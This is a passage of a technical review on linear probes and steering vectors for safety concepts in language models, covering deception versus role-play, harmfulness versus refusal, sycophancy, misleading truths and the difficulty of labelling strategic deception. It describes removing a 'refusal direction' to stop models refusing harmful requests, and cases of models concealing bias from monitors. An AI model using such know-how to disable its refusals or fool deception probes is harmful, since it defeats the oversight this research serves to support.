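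Nobody has labels for deceptions they haven't yet seen, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to read the scenes that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast would matter for deception elsewhere. One highly rated component separated denying or deflecting from giving details. The 19 best-rated components closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. These figures come from one model and one training set.

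Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, instead choose the directions by having a model play different characters. Llama 3.2 3B answered the same questions as its usual self, while playing eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and while playing seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and kept the three directions along which the averages varied most. Probes limited to these directions transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes on the full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Results were broadly similar with an 8-billion-parameter model.

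They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a critic. The five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. This gives some support to the idea that sycophancy involves several distinct concepts, though the deception datasets showed no such clear grouping. The three directions from the characters also improved transfer between the two sycophancy groups.

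Directions built from the deceptive and sycophantic characters together also helped probes trained on one behaviour detect the other. This is useful for detecting misbehaviour in general, but a probe that responds to both behaviours can't tell them apart. The method also confounds deception with role-play again, because every deceptive example used to find the directions comes from a model playing a dishonest character. Running von Klinski and colleagues' same-prompt test on these probes would show how much they depend on the character.

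## Experiments that separate one safety concept from its companion

A probe's failure on new data doesn't by itself show what the probe was responding to. To test whether it was responding to a particular correlated concept, researchers need examples with both the target concept and the correlated one, with each alone, and with neither, matched as closely as possible in other respects. They can then vary one concept while holding the other fixed, and score the probe on each comparison separately.

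The running example of deception and role-play shows why the separate scores matter. The table gives AUROCs for two probes at the usual noise level (s = 0.09). One has weights u, so role-play does not affect its score, and the other has weights u + 0.8v, the difference in means.

| Examples compared | u alone | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive against honest, original mixture | 0.991 | 0.990 |
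| Deceptive against honest, role-play fixed | 0.991 | 0.967 |
| Role-play against no role-play, deception fixed | 0.500 | 0.930 |
| Deception alone against role-play alone | 0.991 | 0.644 |

On the original mixture, the two probes perform almost identically. Holding role-play fixed barely separates them either, because a cue that never changes can't cause a probe to confuse honest and deceptive examples. Von Klinski and colleagues' test with a shared character's prompt also holds role-play fixed, so a probe could pass it and still respond to the character. In the third row, a clean deception probe should be at chance, but the difference in means detects role-play almost as well as it detects deception.

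The four combinations also show whether the two concepts' effects add. If they do, the average activation with both concepts, minus the averages with each alone, plus the average with neither, is zero. Any remainder is an effect of the concepts occurring together, beyond the sum of their separate effects.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary data contains few harmful requests that were answered or harmless requests that were refused. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in such data, as Chua, Wu and colleagues describe in *HARC* (2026). They subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones, at a token just before the model's reply. Removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Over-Refusal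 and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that repeating the removal cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

A harmfulness direction could have the same effects, since a model that represents a request as harmful tends to refuse it. Researchers therefore often used the refusal direction to measure harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether the two directions are the same.

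In chat prompts, a few fixed formatting tokens follow the user's instruction and mark the end of the user's turn. In an initial experiment, removing these tokens made models refuse harmful instructions much less often. This suggested that a model might represent an instruction's harmfulness while processing it and compute whether to refuse only afterwards.

They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they grouped the harmful instructions that the model refused into one cluster and the harmless ones that it accepted into another. They then checked which cluster was closer to the harmful instructions that the model accepted, and which was closer to the harmless ones that it refused.

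| Instruction | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Closer to the harmful cluster | Closer to the accepted cluster |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to the harmless cluster | Closer to the refused cluster |

Activations therefore seem to group by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second. The exceptions are requests that the model handled wrongly, so they may also differ from the others in other ways. For example, refused harmless requests probably contain more alarming words. But the wording is the same at both positions, so wording alone can't explain why these requests switch groups between the two positions.

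A later result fits this picture less well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that the harmless requests the model refused overlapped with the requests it answered. Whether requests group by refusal may depend on the model, the layer or the kind of request.

The difference between the cluster averages at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, because a model could represent one concept along different directions at different tokens. Ordinary steering doesn't distinguish the two either, since adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse.

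Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should lead to opposite answers. After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A judgement that the request is harmful leads to "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse leads to "No".

For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, such as making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

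The bomb example shows that the refusal direction does have an effect in this setting. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it would have made "Certainly" more likely.

It's less clear what the refusal direction represents. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that they had named the direction for its effect, and that it may produce words of refusal without any deeper decision to decline. This test therefore doesn't separate refusing from giving a negative answer, which are another correlated pair.

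### A third factor

Crossing two concepts doesn't control for other differences between the examples. Arthur Vigier examines one such difference, whether a sentence is a command or a statement, in the forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*. Vigier wrote 20 sets of four sentences. In one set, the commands ask for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the statements describe bombs or candles.

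He measured all 80 sentences along a direction he built himself from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course". Across nine models, whether a sentence was a command or a statement had a much larger effect than whether its content was harmful or neutral. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how much variation each factor explains, command versus statement averaged 0.64 and harmful versus neutral averaged 0.08.

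Vigier then built a second direction from the differences between harmful and neutral commands. This should have cancelled out the effect of grammar, but the direction still responded mainly to grammar (0.61, against 0.006 for content). He suggests that no single direction represents harmfulness.

His results don't support a claim that strong. The second direction is the first principal component of the 20 differences, and principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the average. The average difference is the natural estimate of harm's direction, so that step would remove the direction he was looking for. The statements also contain no request, so the model has nothing to refuse, and the effect of grammar can't be separated from the effect of making a request.

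The underlying worry is still reasonable. Chua and colleagues, for instance, took 300 harmful requests from one public collection and 300 harmless ones from another, and two collections can easily differ in style as well as in harm.

### Training can join the two again

In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in later layers. They also measured both concepts during the model's reply, with better controls. To measure refusal, they compared refusals with compliant replies to the same harmful requests. They obtained the compliant replies by removing the refusal direction. To measure harmfulness, they compared those compliant replies with replies to harmless requests, so the model complied in both cases.

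At layer 27, each direction from the reply resembled its counterpart from the prompt, and harmfulness was almost perpendicular to refusal. At layer 12, all four directions were similar. The resemblance between prompt and reply makes it less likely that Zhao and colleagues found low similarity only because they compared different tokens. The low similarity within the reply is harder to interpret, because the same harmful replies have a positive sign in one subtraction and a negative sign in the other, which lowers the similarity.

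Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to couple the two concepts, so that recognising harm would reliably lead to refusal. The training penalised the model when a harmful request failed to activate either direction strongly enough, and when a harmless request activated either one. Afterwards, the directions were much more similar in the trained layers, 25 to 28, and in the layers after them, while earlier layers barely changed.

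Whether two concepts can be separated therefore depends on both the model's training and the tool. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks merged features that always occurred together, and this fine-tuning favors similar merging because it rewards only two of the four combinations. A developer with separate probes for harm and refusal would need to retest them after such training.

Other training can affect one concept without much affecting the other. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed.

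### Sycophantic agreement and honest agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that a direction fitted for sycophancy can easily capture agreement in general. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* addresses this by crossing agreement with correctness. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, including simple arithmetic and facts about cities.

| | The model's answer is correct | The model's answer is incorrect |
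|---|---|---|
| It agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| It disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model that answers 5 is agreeing sycophantically. The researchers also added praise for the user to some responses, whether or not the claim was true. For each behaviour, they took the average activation on examples of that behaviour and subtracted the average on all other examples.

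In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. These layers mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and probes in the middle layers separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Several other models showed the same pattern.

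Steering was also selective. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. The praise direction in Llama 3.1 8B had a larger main effect, 38.8 points, but was less selective, with a side effect of 7.9 points.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* concludes that the behaviours have distinct representations that can be steered independently. For the two kinds of agreement, though, there is a simpler explanation. Suppose the model represents only whether it is agreeing, along a direction a, and whether its answer is correct, along a perpendicular direction c. If the four combinations are equally common, subtracting the averages gives

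sycophantic agreement: (2/3)(a − c)

genuine agreement: (2/3)(a + c).

The cosine similarity of these two directions is (|a|² − |c|²)/(|a|² + |c|²). It is 0.99 when c is about 7% as long as a, and 0.07 when c is about 93% as long. The directions could therefore diverge between layers simply because the model computes whether the answer is correct after it detects the agreement.

The same picture predicts that steering will be selective. Adding a − c pushes the model towards agreeing and towards being wrong. Both pushes favour agreement if the user's claim is false, but they work against each other if it is true, because agreeing then means being right, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

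The experiments are therefore good evidence against a single agreement feature that produces both behaviours, but they don't show that the model represents sycophancy as such. Showing that would require the average activations in the four cells to depart from the additive pattern, which the design makes easy to check.

Praise lacks a comparable control, because the researchers didn't distinguish deserved praise from flattery. Their "sycophantic praise" direction may represent praise of any kind.

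The separation was weaker on more natural data. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, steering changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the other behaviours, and genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. In conversations where the user keeps pressing a false belief, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

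### Facts, opinions and truthfulness

Sycophantic agreement may be more than one concept. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two versions of it in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the factual version, a model corrects a user's false claim, then accepts it when the user objects. In the opinion version, the model starts out neutral, then adopts the user's opinion. They trained a probe on each version and tested each probe on both.

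| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual probe on factual / opinion examples | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion / factual examples | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

The two versions look like nearly one concept in Gemma but two in Llama, so whether sycophancy is a single concept may depend on the model, even among models of similar size. In Llama, a probe trained on both versions together scored 0.92 on each even though their directions are nearly perpendicular, which confirms that a successful joint probe is not evidence of a shared concept.

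Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length and the wording of the user's objection, but they acknowledge that other differences between the two datasets probably remain. They also found that steering Llama with two separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined direction. Part of this gain may come from having two steering strengths to adjust instead of one.

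Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues separated sycophancy from truthfulness in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026). They trained probes on individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to recognise when a model abandons a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. They compared the resulting directions with a "truthful" direction that Kenneth Li and colleagues had developed to make single answers more accurate.

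The truthfulness and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 and shared about a third of their 32 most informative heads. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards truthfulness made the model's first and second answers more accurate but didn't reduce the rate at which it abandoned correct answers. Steering against sycophancy reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4%. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced the rate from 51.7% to 25.0%, although steering along a random direction also lowered it, to 42.7%.

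The model starts with a correct answer in every training example for the sycophancy probes, so changing the answer always makes it wrong. The probes could therefore have learned to recognise changed answers in general. When users challenged Gemma's answers, it changed from right to wrong in 21% of cases and from wrong to right in 11%. If a probe also responds to the changes from wrong to right, it detects giving way to the user rather than sycophancy.

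One printed example suggests that steering did more than suppress deferential language. The steered model was asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans or to the Stegosaurus. When the user objected to its correct answer, the model still apologised but did not change the answer.

### Correlated personality traits

Separating concepts pair by pair takes a lot of work when a developer wants to monitor many traits. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It produces examples with and without the trait and takes the difference in means.

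This procedure does not keep other traits constant, and later studies of trait directions found substantial overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60. Steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, though this effect was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried to separate the directions by making them all perpendicular. This made steering much weaker, so the paper adjusted only the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

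Making directions perpendicular carries the same risk as Nelson and colleagues' overlap penalty. If the model's own directions aren't perpendicular, the adjusted ones are wrong. To learn whether an overlap comes from the examples or from the model, researchers would need examples with some characters who are nervous but careful and others who are calm but careless.

### Misleading with true statements

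A speaker can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives an example from an American court case. An examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it concealed that he had also had personal accounts.

| | Meant to mislead | Not meant to mislead |
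|---|---|---|
| True statement | Bronston's answer | An honest answer |
| Statement the speaker knows is false | A lie | A line in a play |

Berger first tested whether models can recognise misleading truths. He gave three open models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading but true answer, and told them to deceive without lying. After seeing two worked examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times, but Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times.

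He then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using isolated statements for one version and statements presented as answers to questions for the other. The table shows the share of each type of answer that the probes classified as false.

| Model and probe | Misleading truths | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, isolated statements | 54% | 84% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 74% | 84% | 7% |
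| Gemma, isolated statements | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 64% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral, isolated statements | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 82% | 65% | 19% |

Truth probes trained on isolated statements miss about half of the statements that are true but misleading, so detecting lies is not enough to detect all deception. Training probes on dialogue lets them catch many of the misleading truths they would otherwise miss. Berger suggests that probes trained this way may detect deceptiveness as well as falsity.

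Other features of the misleading truths could also explain why the probes flagged them. Even when the sentences appeared alone, with no question to evade, the probes flagged misleading truths about twice as often as honest answers or more, so something in the sentences themselves, such as unusual facts or wording, must contribute. In dialogue, the misleading answers also tend not to answer the question, so a probe could flag them as irrelevant. For example, one reply to a question about what hippopotamuses eat is a statement about the prey of African predators.

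Irrelevant but harmless answers would test this explanation, and fictional statements would fill the empty cell in the design. The probe experiment is also limited because Berger supplied the answers, so the model was reading deceptive text rather than deceiving anyone.

Berger proposes looking instead for what the model represents as true and what it represents the listener as believing. Deception would then be an attempt to make the listener's beliefs differ from the model's. This definition covers Bronston's answer and excludes the line in a play. But people usually believe true things, so the two kinds of belief are also correlated, and separating them requires examples of listeners who are mistaken.

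### Why so few examples of deception have a certain label

Researchers can fill the four cells only if they can tell which cell each example belongs in. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers usually can't do this for deception. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label an example this way, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

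They give several cases that look like deception but have another plausible explanation.

| Case | Other explanation |
|---|---|
| A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice | A trained reflex |
| A loan-assessment model that conceals a bias from a monitor by describing some nationalities more critically | A habit that training rewarded, without any plan to conceal |
| A model playing a secret service agent who lies to the president | Writing fiction |
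| A model that gives a wrong answer to a user who claims to be building a bioweapon | An attempt to refuse while obeying an instruction to reply with one letter |
| Gemini, told that it is the model Qwen, says that it is Qwen | An honest mistake |

An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner will believe. A poker player who bluffs does act on a view of what the opponent thinks. To tell these behaviours apart, a researcher has to change the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit. Similar tests are possible with models, but each case needs its own investigation.

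The next two cases concern role-play and instructions. The secret service scene comes from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, most judged most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. The question itself may have made the models more likely to call a prompt implausible, but the style of Gemini's answer had already suggested that it was writing fiction.

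In the bioweapon case, Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this, although it might have been unable to avoid revealing it.

A statement that contradicts the model's neutral answer isn't a lie if the new prompt has changed what the model believes. In the Qwen case, Gemini held to that identity under questioning and gave it up only when shown convincing evidence or given prompts close to jailbreaks. This persistence disappeared when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. In the MASK scenes, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its own identity. Similar prompts can therefore produce either a sincere error or a performance.

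### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds and think each is useful but insufficient.

Researchers could try to detect statements that the model knows are false, whatever its intentions. Examples are easier to produce, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction. Smith and colleagues suggest that such a detector would catch all strategic deception, but Berger disputes this. Smith and colleagues also propose asking follow-up questions and checking the answers, which could help with statements that are true but misleading. Bronston, for example, would have had to lie about his personal accounts or admit to them if he had been asked about them directly.

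Researchers could also use the reasoning that many models write out before answering, and label a response deceptive when that reasoning states a plan to deceive. Such a statement is clear evidence, but this method labels every unspoken deception as honest. Deceiving and writing about deceiving then have the same labels in the data, so a probe for either gets the same score.

A third option is to train a belief into a model, for instance with invented documents, and then train the model to conceal it. The researcher still has to check that the model acquired the belief, which is harder when the model conceals it well, because the researcher can't simply ask. Beliefs that affect other behaviour are more promising, such as the hidden belief about the user's gender in a model that Cooney and colleagues later trained.

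The fourth workaround is to study deception that arises naturally, especially in agents that use software tools. When a chat model contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement it believes, whereas an agent can act on one belief while asserting another. But natural behaviour also has more possible causes, and much of it may be reflexive.

The last is to train the detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can show that this has worked without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would need such proof before taking a costly step like halting a deployment. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

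Smith and colleagues are still fairly hopeful about the field. They expect tactical deception to be identifiable in AI systems, since biologists have identified it in some primates and crows despite similar difficulties. They recommend checking existing test scenarios for role-play, studying how prompts change beliefs, and paying more attention to agents.

Berger's more practical reply is that a probe that recognises an answer as misleading is useful even if the model picked that answer by reflex in a fictional scene. This is right for a tool that warns users about false or misleading output, since the user is misinformed either way. But such a probe doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model is scheming against its developers.

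Researchers who use the four-combination design don't have to settle whether a lie told in character counts as deception, as long as they label role-play separately and report a score for each combination. They still need examples of deception without role-play, and the best source is probably an agent whose actions contradict its statements.

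## What interventions add, and what they leave open

A probe can read a signal that the rest of the model does not use. Steering tests whether the signal affects behaviour, so reading and steering together are a stronger test than either alone, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out. Researchers hope steering can also determine which concept a direction carries. If adding a direction makes a model more sycophantic and changes no other behaviour, the direction seems to carry only sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* relies partly on results of this kind, which held at two steering strengths in each of three models.

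We can't prove whether a direction is pure or a mixture just by checking whether intervening on it has a side effect on a second concept.

### One side effect, three possible causes

Suppose a researcher adds a supposed deception direction in the running example. Deception rises by one unit, and the researcher's measure of role-play rises by 0.8. There are three possible reasons:

- The direction is a mixture, u + 0.8v, like the difference in means.
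- The direction is exactly u, but later layers link the two concepts, so a model pushed to deceive starts playing a character.
- The direction is u and role-play hasn't changed, but the measure of role-play also responds to deception.

Several of these can be true at once. Let b be the amount of role-play in the direction, g the strength of the link, and m the measure's response to deception. Steering along the direction raises the role-play reading by b + g + m, and a single experiment measures only this sum, which can be zero even when its parts are not. For example, if b = 0.8, m = 0, and later layers suppress role-play during deception so that g = −0.8, the direction appears to contain no role-play.

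Steering often has unexplained side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three open models against refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured how their other behaviours changed. Steering against one kind of hallucination, which includes contradicting the supplied text, shifted political views to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering against bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in two of the models. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition causes these effects by making a direction overlap with unrelated concepts, but say their data can't establish this.

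In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped side effects among 67 behaviours in three open models. Between 33% and 50% of pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. Roughly 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or terser.

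The similarity of two steering vectors accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

If a single correlation had contaminated both directions, the two effects would have the same sign. For example, if deception often involves role-play, the deception direction includes some role-play and the role-play direction includes some deception. Opposite signs must have another cause, such as a one-way link in later layers, a third concept, or different correlations in the two sets of examples.

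Links inside a model are easiest to recognise when researchers have planted them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Training on the documents alone did not make the model show either habit. But when the researchers instructed it to use the rubber-duck style, without mentioning friendship, 45% of its answers to test questions discouraged friendships. The same instructions produced no such answers without the document training.

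Steering towards one habit could bring out the other too. A mixed steering vector can't explain the result with instructions, which didn't involve a vector. That result shows that the model links the habits, but not at which layer. If early layers turn one habit into both, a direction measured at a middle layer will contain both, however well the researcher chose the examples.

An intervention can appear to have a side effect because the probe measuring it is faulty. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness, how fully they change the target concept, and selectivity, how little they change others. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) calculates selectivity with a probe for the second concept. If an intervention on deception moves a role-play probe's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, selectivity is 0.4, even if only deception changed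 and the probe responded to that. Mueller and colleagues also measured side effects with probes, so some of the poor selectivity they found may come from the probes.

### A good detector can be a poor control

Steering with a probe's weights can change other concepts too, even when the probe is perfect. In the two-concept example from the first section, deception has the direction (1, 0), role-play has (1, 1), and the weights (1, −1) detect deception without error. Adding these weights to an activation raises deception by two units and lowers role-play by one, because (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

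*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls this a type mismatch, because the vector used to read a concept isn't the one that moves the activation along it. The paper's proposed correction for the last layer converts the activation into the average of the tokens' output vectors, weighted by the tokens' predicted probabilities. It then adds the probe's weights to that average and converts the result back into an activation.

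One steering method provably produces the activation that changes the model's predictions least among all those with a chosen probe score. If the concept's probabilities also separate cleanly from the rest, that activation changes other concepts least too. Steering "He is my" from "father" towards "mother" would then leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The proof assumes the probe is correct, so the method doesn't help if the probe itself blends two concepts.

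Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how well the same directions detect and steer truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions ranged from a covariance-corrected probe to the plain difference in means, and steering strengths were set so that each disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. But for truthfulness, the best probes steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and directions between them steered better than either.

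A probe that steers badly may still detect the right concept. The difference in means steers well, but that isn't a reason to trust it, since some of its effect may come from correlated concepts. Sadeghi and Becker's check on neutral text can't detect this because it doesn't measure a second concept.

The gap between detection and control also varies by concept. Galeone (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a direction that perfectly separated real from invented entities, but its cosine similarity with the direction that made the model refuse was only 0.12. For output format, a single direction worked for both detection and control.

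SAE latents show a similar split. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents in two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent after a neutral phrase promotes tokens from the list.

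An early-layer latent that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength and produced "school school school" at high strength. A later-layer latent for hair scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents scored highly on both. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that the latents most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

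Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised Gemma 2 9B's average on a steering benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with lower scores from an earlier study. The filter also drops concepts whose latents fail it, so the averages before and after cover different concepts. Output scores suit concepts with a characteristic vocabulary, such as hair, but deception has no such vocabulary. A high output score also doesn't guarantee that a latent won't affect other concepts.

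### Splitting a truth probe into latents

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE to test which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. Gemma 2 9B judged factual statements after being told to answer deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. The top 100 latents in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. They then removed groups of latents and counted how many answers flipped.

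| Removed from the activations | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 16 latents chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 latents to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing a larger group of 54 latents that were high in both rankings flipped 27%, while removing 54 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%. On held-out data the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

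Alignment with a probe is therefore a poor guide to which latents the model uses. But the latents that affect the probe's reading and those that drive behaviour can overlap. The group in the table that flipped the most answers also changed the probe's reading the most, and the researchers had selected it using only the probe and the latents' activity.

It's also unclear what the latents high in both rankings represent. In one test, removing 16 of them flipped 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers but only 4 of its 90 "False" answers, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Latents that push the model towards answering "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern. The intervention shows that the latents affect the answer, but it doesn't distinguish a representation of truth from a bias towards the word "True".

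Tiwari and colleagues also report two reasons to be cautious about the method. First, an ordinary logistic regression probe stayed at least 98% accurate whatever the regularisation, but only about four of its top 30 latents under the strongest penalty were also in the top 30 with no penalty. The set of latents that a probe relies on is therefore not well defined. Second, when they tried the method on a probe for code that cheats its tests, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and removing latents hardly changed the probe's predictions on the original activations.

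### Different vectors, the same outputs

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out a steering vector even in principle. For a small push, steering with a vector v at strength α changes the model's next-token scores by approximately αJv. The matrix J contains the slope of every score with respect to every number in the activation. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the scores, then Jv₀ = 0 and

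J(v + v₀) = Jv.

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v then leaves the scores unchanged, so more output data from that prompt can't help choose between v and the resulting vectors.

The paper's conclusions go further than its proof, because J changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the scores depend only on the first for one prompt and only on the second for another. Each prompt then has an invisible direction, but no direction is invisible for both. Ambiguity across all prompts requires a direction that is invisible for all of them, and Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that one exists.

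The theorem also doesn't cover the ambiguity between u and u + 0.8v. Vectors that are equivalent under the theorem produce the same next-token scores. But if role-play affects what the model writes, u and u + 0.8v produce different outputs, and a good measure of role-play can tell them apart.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered once with v and once with v plus a random perpendicular vector, then compared classifier scores for the outputs. They treated a standardised difference (Cohen's d) below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

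This shows that trait scores are not very sensitive to extra components, which a steering vector may well contain. But the altered vector still includes all of v, so the result doesn't show that another direction could replace v.

A second test compared the effects of v with those of the first principal component of the activations, and the differences were all below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but their effects differed by only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this result striking, but it could mean that neither vector changed sentiment much.

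The next-token scores point to a different conclusion than the classifiers do. An invisible direction would barely change these scores, but adding the perpendicular vector changed Qwen's by 85–105% as much as steering did, and Llama's by 54–84%.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these changes were smaller than the difference between steering with v and steering with a random vector, with a ratio of 0.67–0.73 in Qwen. But swapping v for a random vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if no direction is invisible.

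They also repeated the perpendicular-vector test on new topics and genres. Most differences were small, and none of the changes in prompts caused a dramatic breakdown. But on prompts like those used to find the vectors, Cohen's d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, far above their threshold. They attribute this to higher variance in the classifiers' scores, but higher variance alone would normally make d smaller, because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation.

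| Conclusion | Support |
|---|---|
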